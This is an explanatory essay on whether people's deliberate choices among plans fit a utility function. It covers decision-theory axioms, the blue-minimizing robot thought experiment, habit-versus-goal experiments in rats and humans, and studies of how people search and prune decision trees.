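# Do People's Deliberate Choices Among Plans Fit a Utility Function?

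## What it would mean for plan choice to fit a utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Economists commonly model a person as choosing the option whose outcome has the highest number. Real people do not obviously behave like this. They do a great deal without choosing at all, and their choices may change if someone rewords the problem or adds an option, or if a month passes. The natural place to look for a fit is in the choices that people stop and think about.

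Suppose a nurse, Maria, wants to leave the ward. She could retrain as a teacher, move into hospital management or open a café with her sister. She imagines each plan a few years on, considers the money, the hours and whether she would be any good at it, and chooses teaching. This is *deliberate plan choice*, which means picking one of several imagined courses of action by considering where each would lead. If Maria touches a hot pan, she pulls her hand back without comparing anything. This reflex is a *fixed programme*, behaviour that a cue triggers and that runs the same way whether or not it achieves anything. If she drives to the hospital by mistake in her first week of teacher training, that is a *habit*, a learned response that persists for a time after its result has lost its value. Psychologists have experiments for telling habits from deliberate choices.

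### Preferences and the axioms

Maria *prefers* teaching to management if she evaluates teaching as better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preference as a person's comparative evaluation. Whether a utility function fits Maria depends on the pattern of her preferences, and decision theorists state the required pattern as a short list of axioms.

*Completeness* means that for any two options, Maria prefers one or finds them equally good. She fails it if she cannot compare management with the café. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can happen in more than one way. Perhaps she has not thought hard enough, and more thought would lead her to one particular answer. Perhaps more thought could lead her to either answer. Or perhaps no amount of thought would help, as with someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would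 be worse than losing the giant panda. Only in the first case does she already have a complete ranking to discover. In the second case, her eventual answer is a *constructed preference*, one she forms while choosing rather than reading it off a stored ranking.

*Transitivity* means that if she finds teaching at least as good as management, and management at least as good as the café, then she finds teaching at least as good as the café. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how someone might violate this condition. A person choosing among three cars compares one pair mainly on speed, the next mainly on safety and the last mainly on looks, because a different feature stands out each time. Each comparison is sensible enough, but the person can end up preferring the first car to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

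With a finite list of options, a basic utility function needs only completeness and transitivity. Maria can rank her plans from best to worst and number them 3, 2, 1. The numbers 100, 7, 0 would work equally well, because only the order matters.

*Context-independence* means that her choice between two plans does not depend on features of the situation that leave the outcomes unchanged. One such feature is which other plans are available. If Maria picks teaching from all three plans, she should still pick it after her sister withdraws from the café. Well-known counterexamples include a polite guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. Another guest is happy to stay for tea until his host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and then he goes home. Neither guest seems confused. Taking the last apple is rude, and the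 second guest learns something about his host from the offer of cocaine, so the extra item changed something each guest cared about.

Because Maria's plans have uncertain outcomes, her preferences also need to satisfy *independence*. If she prefers teaching to management, she should prefer a coin toss between teaching and staying on the ward over a coin toss between management and staying on the ward. She is equally likely to stay on the ward either way, so that possibility shouldn't affect her preference.

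### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked with *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Their 1944 theorem needs one more axiom, *continuity*. If Maria ranks teaching above management and management above the café, there must be some lottery between teaching and the café that she finds exactly as good as management. People sometimes object that they would accept no risk of death for $10. The standard reply is that they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

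According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The list doesn't include context-independence because the theorem starts from a single ranking of lotteries that stays the same whatever other options are available, which is already a substantial assumption about real people.

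Under the theorem, the numbers also measure how far apart Maria's plans are relative to one another. If the café is set at 0 and teaching at 1, and Maria finds management exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of teaching with a 1/4 chance of the café, then management gets 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5 it would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way from the café to teaching. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the numbers do not measure how much Maria wants anything in absolute terms, or whether she wants it more than her sister does.

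Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the 1950s. In this version of it, someone draws one of 100 tickets at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they do not want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4, since they may well get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No utility function gives both answers. If L2 has the higher expected utility in the first pair, then after cancelling the last column

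0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0).

If L3 has the higher expected utility in the second pair, cancelling the last column gives the same inequality the other way round.

Somebody with these preferences can still rank all four lotteries without cycles, for example in the order L2, L1, L3, L4. So a utility function in the basic sense, which assigns a number to each whole lottery, fits her preferences. The stronger claim that those numbers are averages over outcomes is false for her. A result that refutes expected utility may therefore still be consistent with a plain ranking.

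### Two senses of utility

The theorem starts from a set of preferences and gives a way of writing them down, so it doesn't describe what goes on in Maria's head.

Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, illustrates this by distinguishing two theories that are often both called "expected utility". In the older theory, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, utilities determine preferences. Read as psychology, this means Maria works out how much utility each outcome of an option would give her, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. She does this for every option and takes the one with the largest total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory starts with preferences instead. Maria ranks the lotteries somehow and takes the top one. A theorist computes the utility function afterwards, so it plays no part in her decision.

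"Utility" may mean a description of choices or a quantity that the mind computes. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage meant the description when they wrote in 1948 that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". On their view, it would not matter if psychologists never found a trace of the calculation. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in 2008 and treated "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. Moscati (2021) reports in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that critics replied that a choice may also contain a mistake, or may come from a rule of thumb that involves no ranking. The critics seem right, at least for present purposes, because if choosing and maximising utility were the same thing, there would be nothing to find out about whether people maximise utility when they choose.

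The two senses need different evidence. Whether a utility function describes a person's choices depends on the pattern of those choices, however the person arrived at them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, so a good fit does not prove deliberation. It also does not prove that anyone computes utilities. Preferences that obey the axioms could in principle have little to do with the person's actual beliefs and desires, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs and desires that match the function would usually be the best explanation of the fit. To show that the mind computes a utility, one would want evidence about how people decide as well as what they choose.

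### The money pump

The usual argument against having cyclic preferences is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves a person with such preferences poorer, even though each trade is acceptable to them.

Suppose Maria holds a place on a teaching course (A). She prefers A to a place on a management course (B), B to a place on a catering course (C), and C to A. A broker charges a dollar per swap. She pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now holds A again but has three dollars less, and the broker can repeat the swaps. This assumes that Maria can combine places with money and that each swap is worth some payment to her however much she has already paid.

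The pump also depends on Maria not looking ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that taking B will tempt her into buying back A. She therefore stops at C, having paid one dollar for something she prefers to what she had. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump but gives another version that works despite it. In this version, the broker asks for his dollar first. If Maria pays, she keeps A and the offers end. If she refuses, he will offer B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A. Maria reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, so at the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Her first choice is therefore between B and A less a dollar. Since she prefers A to B by more than a dollar, she pays, although she could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer.

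This is an argument that circular preferences are irrational, but it is not evidence about whether people have them. There is a separate dispute about whether it shows that any competent agent must have a utility function.

### What counts as the same outcome

Maria could escape the broker by insisting that "A, when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from plain A. But if every change in the situation makes a new outcome, no choices are ever inconsistent, and a utility function trivially fits everybody.

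Some redescription is clearly fair. In Thoma's example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though she has both in the house each day. Described as "coffee" and "tea", the choices conflict. Indifference would explain them, but Thoma would have made the same choice each day even if a flatmate had mislaid the drink she chose, so she is not indifferent. The conflict disappears once the description includes an important meeting on the second day and her wish to stay calm for it.

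Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Applying it requires judging what it is rational to care about, and people will disagree about some cases, but many are easy. Maria may reasonably care that a job comes with night shifts. It is hard to see why she should care whether a brochure says that nine in ten graduates find work or that one in ten does not. If the change in wording changes her choice, that is a *context effect*. An experimenter testing for a utility function has to decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same, or else any failure to fit one can be explained away later.

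### Four readings

"Her choices fit a utility function" could mean at least four things.

On the *exact reading*, one utility function fits all of Maria's deliberate choices. A single clear reversal would refute this. For example, she might pick teaching over management, then pick management ten minutes later, having learned nothing new, and each time she would have turned down a small bonus to switch. Because she would have turned down the bonus, she wasn't indifferent between the two, and ten minutes is so short that it is hard to say her tastes have changed.

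The *approximate reading* adds random error, so Maria has one utility function but sometimes slips. A few reversals are expected, but a reversal that consistently goes the same way counts against this reading. Suppose she prefers teaching and slips one time in five. If she is asked many times, she picks teaching about 80% of the time. If she instead picks it 80% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, a single ranking can account for both figures only if she errs more than half the time under one of the wordings, and it would be odd to call errors that frequent slips.

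Defenders of the *corrected reading* can accept such a result, because they hold that one utility function would fit Maria's choices once her mistakes were removed, including those that always push in the same direction. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe this as a common response among economists who study how people depart from the standard model. They object that it implicitly assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside an outer psychological shell. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea without the inner agent, by treating rationality as a matter of how preferences fit together rather than how the person reasons.

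The corrected reading is testable only if "mistake" is defined independently of the fit, for example as misreading the question or getting a sum wrong. If any choice that spoils the fit counts as a mistake, no choice could count against the reading. Given an independent definition, it is evidence against the reading when people who understand the problem, have time and see the conflict in their answers still stand by both. Allais's lotteries are an obvious test, since many people who find the independence axiom compelling in the abstract see nothing irrational in violating it there.

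On the *local reading*, Maria ranks her plans within each decision but has no single ranking across decisions. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, bases a view of this kind on experiments in which the form of a question changes people's preferences. In one, students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and a job paying $36,500 with 5 days, and most took the higher salary. Later they named the salary that would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the job with 15. Most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with the longer holiday. Kim concludes that people often build their preferences for the problem in front of them, and that decision theory's usual demand for coherent preferences applies only within that problem. Kim thinks there is more to being rational than meeting this demand, and gives a separate account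 of rationality across decisions that allows people to be rational to varying degrees.

Kim also argues that nobody could have a single ranking for every possible decision, because it would have to cover every possible consequence, even owning a donkey in a blue hat. This seems a strong objection to the idea that Maria has such a ranking in her head. It is a weaker objection to a function that only describes her choices, because she doesn't need to have thought about the donkey for a function to describe them.

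The local reading can fail in two ways. Maria's preferences might be circular even within one decision, in which case there is no ranking there either. Or her preferences might carry over from one decision to another. If the rate at which she trades salary for free time when choosing a job also predicts whether she takes unpaid leave two years later, however the questions are asked, then something is shared across her decisions.

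The corrected and local readings are the hardest to separate, since both allow for steady context effects. One way to distinguish them is to show Maria two of her answers that conflict. If she has one underlying ranking, careful thought should lead her to give up the same answer whichever she saw first. If she has no such ranking, her revision is another decision, and which answer she gives up may depend on how someone asks the question.

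## Telling deliberate choice from habit and fixed programmes

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) introduce the question of how habits and goals guide action with the example of a professor who walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows that it recently closed for renovations. He then notices his mistake and goes round to an open door. His first approach was a habit, because the old door still cued him to walk to it even though doing so no longer got him into the building. He took the detour in order to get inside, so it was not a habit.

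The basic test is to change what an action leads to, leave the cue alone, and see whether the behaviour changes. The person has to learn about the change in some way other than by repeating the action. Suppose Maria buys lunch every day from the same stall. If she stops after the food has made her ill three times, the bad experiences may simply have weakened the habit. If she stops because she reads that the stall failed a hygiene inspection, she has probably considered what eating there today could lead to.

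### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) applies this kind of test to an imaginary robot. The robot rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser wherever the blue reading passes a threshold. Anyone watching would be tempted to say that its goal is to eliminate blue objects.

Each time the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it fires through the hologram, without effect. It never fires at the projector, although destroying it would get rid of the blue. If someone fits the camera with a lens that makes yellow things register as blue, the robot does nothing to stop them, and then shoots yellow things. Alexander adds that a side module with human-level intelligence would make no difference. The module could understand holograms perfectly and be ashamed of shooting at yellow, but the laser would still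 fire whenever the reading passed the threshold. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

One could save the utility function by making it more complicated, for instance "minimise whatever currently registers as blue, except in the case of holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. We would be doing the same thing if we redescribed Maria's outcomes until none of her choices could count as inconsistent.

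A commenter who works with control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity near a set level, objected that the robot does have a goal, because in its normal surroundings it keeps the number of blue objects at zero. On this view, having a goal means no more than that, and the hologram shows only that the robot cannot correct for some disturbances. The commenter compared the robot to a thermostat, which on a workbench is a switch that responds to the temperature at its sensor, but in a room keeps the temperature steady. If someone holds a candle to the sensor, the rest of the room goes cold, but this reveals little about what the thermostat does on an ordinary day.

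Alexander replied that a robot with the real goal of killing terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to make it build cars instead, since the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimizing robot would let anyone rewrite its program, so its supposed goal and its program lead to different predictions about its behaviour. He later accepted that the robot has goals if the word is used broadly enough, and restated his point as the claim that those goals are not context-independent or reflective.

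By then they were partly arguing about what a word meant. Resistance to reprogramming seems too demanding a test for sorting human behaviour. A dog that finds a way round a new fence to reach its food is acting for the sake of the food, whether or not it would resist training that changed its tastes. It is more useful here to follow another commenter's suggestion that in goal-driven behaviour the means vary while the end stays fairly constant. The professor can use other doors, but the robot has only its laser and its threshold, so its behaviour is a fixed programme, even if it reliably removes blue objects in the right surroundings.

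Alexander later used similar thought experiments about people. When he is on a diet, a cookie in front of him tempts him. If there were no cookie, only a red button that would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would happily press a green button that removed his urge to eat the cookie. Little Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed his ambition, because without it he would never become an astronaut. If someone distracted him and he missed the chance to apply to astronaut school, he would later be angry. Alexander concludes that Timmy has a preference, whereas the dieter has only an urge.

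The buttons test different things. The red one removes the cue and keeps the result, which is a fair way to look for a habit. But a dieter who wants the taste of a cookie has no reason to want one delivered straight to his stomach. The green one tests whether a person is glad to have the desire. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes would press it. She may still check which garage is open late, find that it has sold out of her brand and drive to another, and by the basic test that trip is deliberate plan choice.

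### The digger wasp

The best-known animal example of a fixed programme is the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to check, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. On one occasion this happened forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that seems thoughtful but is mechanical.

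Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports and found mixed results. The French naturalist Henri Fabre described the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described another colony of the same species where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on one wasp over several days, and each time she abandoned the routine after the cricket had been moved a handful of times. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source, a popular biology book, mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

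Jane Brockmann did the most systematic study in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as fifteen different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop and pulled the prey in from another position, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the trip underground to turn round, so that they come out facing the prey. To skip the visit, they have to learn to turn at the entrance instead. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time stops it from getting stuck in the tunnel. An experimenter who assumes that the visit is only an inspection could therefore wrongly conclude that repeating it is pointless.

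An animal with one rigid routine can still be flexible in other ways. Gerard Baerends, an early ethologist, studied a related wasp that looks after several nests at once. She visits a nest in the morning, and the number of caterpillars she brings later that day depends on how big the larva was and how much food it had left. Yet when Baerends moved a caterpillar away from the entrance, the wasp could repeat the routine of drawing it in as many as twenty times. The term "fixed programme" is therefore best applied to a particular behaviour under particular conditions. The same is true for people, who blink at a puff of air but also plan careers.

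### Three controllers

Many neuroscientists explain this mixture by supposing that the brain has several *controllers*, processes that each evaluate actions in their own way and influence what the animal does. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) summarises an account with three controllers by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan.

The *Pavlovian* controller produces built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain. It assigns a high value to approaching food even when approaching doesn't work. In a looking-glass experiment from 1986, the apparatus moved food away when animals approached and closer when they retreated, but the animals kept approaching. Pavlovian control is close to a fixed programme, except that the trigger can be learned, as when a dog salivates at a bell.

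The *model-free* controller stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result. If V is the stored value of pressing a lever and r is the reward that follows, a simple rule is

new V = old V + α(r − old V)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The difference r − V is the *reward prediction error*, the gap between the reward the animal got and the reward it expected. Suppose a rat presses a lever for cheese worth 10, starting from V = 0 with α = 0.5. The stored value goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and ends up near 10.

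Suppose someone then poisons the cheese. The rat learns this by eating some in another cage, away from the lever, and falling ill. The stored value of pressing is still about 10, because the rule changes it only when the rat presses the lever and experiences an outcome. The controller also has no record that the value came from cheese, so it can't work out that the value should fall. The rat therefore keeps pressing, which is how the model-free controller is supposed to produce habits.

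The *model-based* controller calculates an action's value at the moment of choice. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes the controller's two inputs as a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability that an action will lead to each outcome. The reward function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If pressing the lever brings cheese with probability 0.9 and cheese is worth 10, pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Once the rat knows that the cheese is poisoned, the 10 might become −10. The value of pressing then drops to −9 straight away, and the rat stops without having to press the lever again.

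This controller corresponds to deliberate plan choice, and its calculation has the same form as expected utility. Muehlhauser suggested that it might even contain a person's real utility function, but noted that nobody yet knew whether it used anything coherent enough to be called one. The controller is slow, and the computation it needs grows quickly as plans get longer. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017), in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, suggest that this is partly why animals also keep controllers that need less computation. Planning helps a predator stalk its prey, but the delay could be fatal for prey that needs to run.

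### Devaluing the outcome

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson turned the poisoned-cheese idea into a standard experiment with rats in the early 1980s. In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, the animal first learns an action, such as pressing a lever, to get a particular food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, often by pairing it with illness. Finally, the animal can perform the action again, but no food arrives. The experimenter withholds the food because otherwise the animal could discover at the lever that it no longer liked the result, and a model-free learner would slow down too.

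In a later version by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson, rats learned two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain, for two different foods, and the experimenters then devalued one of the foods. A rat that cuts back only on the action that used to produce the devalued food must know something about which action leads to which food, because illness or general listlessness would have reduced both actions. O'Doherty and colleagues report that rats can show this goal-directed pattern, but that after extensive training they tend to keep responding for the devalued food, so an action that begins as deliberate can become a habit.

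Overtraining seemed to affect people much as it did rats. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues gave some people far more practice than others at pressing buttons for snacks, then let everyone eat their fill of one snack. The heavily trained people were less sensitive to that snack's drop in value.

Tricomi's finding has been hard to reproduce. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to create habits in people by training them for longer, two of them aimed at reproducing that finding. Four laboratories then ran a joint experiment, with methods registered in advance, and found no statistical evidence that the amount of training mattered.

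People do form habits outside the laboratory. Many professors, for example, walk up to a closed door because they have used that entrance for years. Experiments may fail to produce habits because participants press buttons for only a few days and know that an experimenter is watching. Still, these failures mean that an experimenter can't assume a choice has become habitual just because the participant has made it many times.

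Carrying on after devaluation doesn't prove that a response is a habit either. *Kicking the habit* (2018) used alternative tests to re-examine one set of experiments on people, and found that the participants had knowledge of the outcomes that could have guided their supposedly habitual responses. In a 1992 study that Rigoli describes, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat until they were full. When pressing no longer produced food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, which looks like a habit. But they had only eaten this food when hungry. Once pressing produced food again and they tasted it on a full stomach, they stopped within a few trials. Rigoli's explanation is that they had still been pressing to get the food, but hadn't yet learned that it was worth little to them when they were full.

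Changing course is therefore stronger evidence against habit than failing to change course is evidence for it. Habit is a poor explanation when someone changes course on hearing that an outcome has changed. But someone who doesn't change course might be acting from habit, might not have taken in the news, or might want something the experimenter has not thought of, such as to seem cooperative.

### The two-step task

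Devaluation usually gives one measurement per person. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeatedly separates the model-free and model-based controllers within one session.

On each trial, a participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so there is always something to learn. Seventeen people did 201 trials each.

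Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen, picks a symbol there and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before a win. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the blue screen's value, and B leads to that screen more often than A does. If the estimate rises by 10 pence, the value of B rises by 7 pence and the value of A by only 3, so this learner becomes more likely to switch to B.

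| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

The participants fell in between. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free account predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as the model-based account predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula in which the value of each first choice was a weighted average:

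value = w × (model-based value) + (1 − w) × (model-free value)

The median w was 0.39, leaving 0.61 for the model-free part. The formula gives both controllers some influence on every trial, so this doesn't mean that people planned on 39% of the trials. The middle half of participants had weights between 0.29 and 0.59.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, give a reason to doubt that these weights are typical of human choice. If they were, there would be little pure deliberation to examine. While studying something else, Feher da Silva and Hare found that participants sometimes responded to rewards in a way that neither controller could explain. They suspected that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about cause and effect, which in one version involved magic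 carpets, mountains and genies. With the story, people made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

Their simulations showed how confusion could look like habit. A participant might wrongly believe that symbol A brings good luck for the rest of the trial. If she chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins, she concludes that A is luckier than she thought and chooses it again. She is planning with a false theory, but her choice matches the model-free prediction. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their informal account of the work, describes ample evidence that real participants form incorrect models of the task.

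Some model-free influence remains even with the improved instructions, though. Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment with these instructions. The model-based part became stronger, but winning still made people more likely to repeat their first choice, whichever transition had occurred. This effect was larger when each option stayed in the same place on the screen, so that the same symbol always went with the same movement. We would expect this if some of the effect came from learned links between a cue and a response, but it is hard to see why a misunderstanding of the probabilities would depend on where the symbols were.

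So the figure of 61% probably overstates how habitual people are when they understand what they are doing, though the true figure is probably above zero. Maria's choice of career also differs from the two-hundredth trial of a gambling game, because she has never retrained as a teacher and so has no stored value for doing it. Past rewards may still affect how attractive a classroom seems when she imagines one.

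### Are the controllers separate?

The two-step experiment provided evidence against the idea that separate planning and habit systems take turns controlling behaviour. Daw and colleagues scanned their participants' brains and looked at the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with model-free prediction errors. If this region housed a separate model-free learner, its signals should not have depended on the structure of the task. Instead, the signals reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, and people whose choices were more model-based tended to have more model-based signals.

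What people learn by planning may also change the values they store. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports such an effect. In one of its experiments, 21 people knew that their first choice would affect which shapes they saw next, but not that colour was the feature that mattered. Their choices showed a model-free influence and no detectable model-based one. Planning requires some idea of what each choice leads to, and without one these people seem to have relied on whatever had worked before.

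Researchers also dispute whether "model-free" is a good description of habit. A model-free learner still aims at reward, but with out-of-date information. On an older view, a habit is a link between a cue and a response that gets stronger each time the person makes the response, and no stored value is involved. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that the division between habits and goals doesn't closely match the division between model-free and model-based learning. They point out that experiments have found cleanly separable brain circuits for habitual and goal-directed behaviour, whereas recent data raise doubts about such a separation for model-free and model-based learning.

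Recent work has moved towards how people shift between strategies. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task with drifting rewards to test whether people can learn to regulate their strategy. They concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between model-based and model-free control. If that is right, relying on a habit can be a sensible response to circumstances. Maria, for example, would waste time if she planned her route to work every morning.

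None of this settles how many systems the brain has, but we don't need to know that to tell whether a choice was deliberate. We can ask whether the person would have chosen differently if they had learned that the outcome had changed. Most career decisions would pass this test easily, as would many answers to an experimenter's questions about jobs or lotteries, if the person was paying attention.

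### Sensitivity to consequences without a single ranking

Someone can pass every one of these tests and still have preferences that don't fit a utility function. The car buyer whose preferences among three cars run in a circle still considers where each choice would lead. She would drop a car as soon as she heard it had faulty brakes, so she would pass a devaluation test. Passing means that making an outcome worse makes her less likely to choose it, which is compatible with circular preferences among the unchanged outcomes.

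The model-based controller must assign a number to each outcome when it calculates, but the numbers can change from one calculation to the next. Rigoli notes that food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. This is compatible with a stable utility function, because "food when hungry" and "food when full" can reasonably count as different outcomes, like Thoma's coffee and tea. Learning can alter the numbers more permanently. In a 2005 experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues, rats saw a neutral signal together with sugar water until the signal became attractive. The experimenters then put the rats off sugar water by making them ill. The rats still worked to produce the signal, so it had become something they wanted for its own sake. A person whose goals shift like this is still planning, but a utility function that fits her choices at one time might not fit them later.

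The two-step task is even less informative on this point, because only money is at stake and everybody prefers more of it. Participants never have to weigh money against free time, or safety against excitement. Maria could earn a perfect model-based score and still reverse her preference between two jobs when someone changes the form of the question.

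## How people search for plans and compare them

When Maria imagines becoming a teacher, she has to imagine getting onto a course, passing it and finding a school, and each step opens up further choices. Psychologists usually picture this as a *decision tree*. The trunk is her present situation, and each branch is an action that leads to a new situation with branches of its own. The model-based controller plans by searching through this tree.

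A planner with unlimited time could find the best path by starting at the tips of the tree and working back with one rule:

value of an action = immediate reward + value of the best action available afterwards

If an action could lead to several situations, the planner averages over them as in expected utility.

The tree of possible plans quickly grows too large to search in full. With two options at each step, there are 8 possible three-step sequences and 256 eight-step sequences. A chess player has about thirty moves to choose from and the opponent has about thirty replies, so looking two moves ahead for each side means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. If Maria had five options every six months for ten years, she would have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible careers. Imagining one per second, she would need about three million years to get through them.

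Nobody chooses a career by comparing every possible plan, so people must use shortcuts. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* lists several that researchers have proposed. A planner might discard a whole branch after reaching an unpromising step, sample a few promising routes, or follow many routes but only to a certain depth. People also break problems into parts. Maria, for example, can aim for a teaching qualification now and choose a school later. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* tested a model in which people pick subgoals that reduce the computation that planning requires. In a large experiment, the model predicted people's subgoals well.

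People do not consider every possible plan. *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, by Phillips, Morris and Cushman, proposes that people first sample a few options, favouring those that have been valuable in the past, and then evaluate only these in the current context. If the café occurs to Maria on Monday but not on Tuesday, she might choose differently on the two days even though she would rank all three plans the same way on both. People with consistent preferences can therefore make inconsistent choices because different plans come to mind at different times.

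### Stopping at a loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people stop exploring a branch when they meet a large loss. This is a form of *pruning*, or cutting part of the tree out of the search.

The 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. From any given box, each key always led to the same next box and had the same payoff. Most moves paid +140, +20 or −20 pence, but some brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. In each round, participants started from a random box and had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. Before the main task, everyone had to show that they knew the layout by reaching a target box in nine trials out of ten.

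Suppose a participant has two moves left and can take either of two routes. The first loses 70 pence and then gains 140, for a total of +70. The second gains 20 pence and then loses 20, for a total of 0. A participant who considers both moves takes the first route, but one who stops looking ahead when she reaches the large loss never counts the gain that follows it. She values the first route at −70 and the second at 0, so she takes the second and ends up 70 pence worse off.

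Huys and colleagues did not assume that people always stop at a large loss. In their model, a planner stops with probability p after a large loss and with probability q after any other move, and whatever lies beyond the stopping point counts as zero. On average, the risky-looking route is then worth

−70 + (1 − p) × 140 = 70 − 140p

If q is zero, the mild route is still worth 0, so the planner favours it once p is greater than one half.

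A model that evaluated every route to its end predicted participants' choices 77% of the time. The best model, which included pruning (stopping the evaluation of a route partway), was right 91% of the time. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. A purely habitual model did far worse, so these people were planning, but without considering every route in full.

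In the 140-pence group, an equally good route always avoided the large loss, so pruning cost nothing. In the other two groups, pruning lost people money, most of all in the 70-pence group, yet these groups showed no sign of pruning less. Participants also treated the same sequence of moves inconsistently. They would accept a large loss at the start of a three-move problem to reach the reward that followed, but they tended to avoid that loss when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

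Pruning improved the model's fit to the data even after the model allowed for people's dislike of losses. Someone who minds losing 70 pence more than she enjoys winning 70 pence can still have a utility function. Huys and colleagues estimated that a large loss weighed about 1.4 times as much as an equal gain. With this weight, the risky-looking route in the example is worth −98 + 140 = 42 and the mild route is worth 20 − 28 = −8, so a planner who looked at both moves would still take the risky-looking route.

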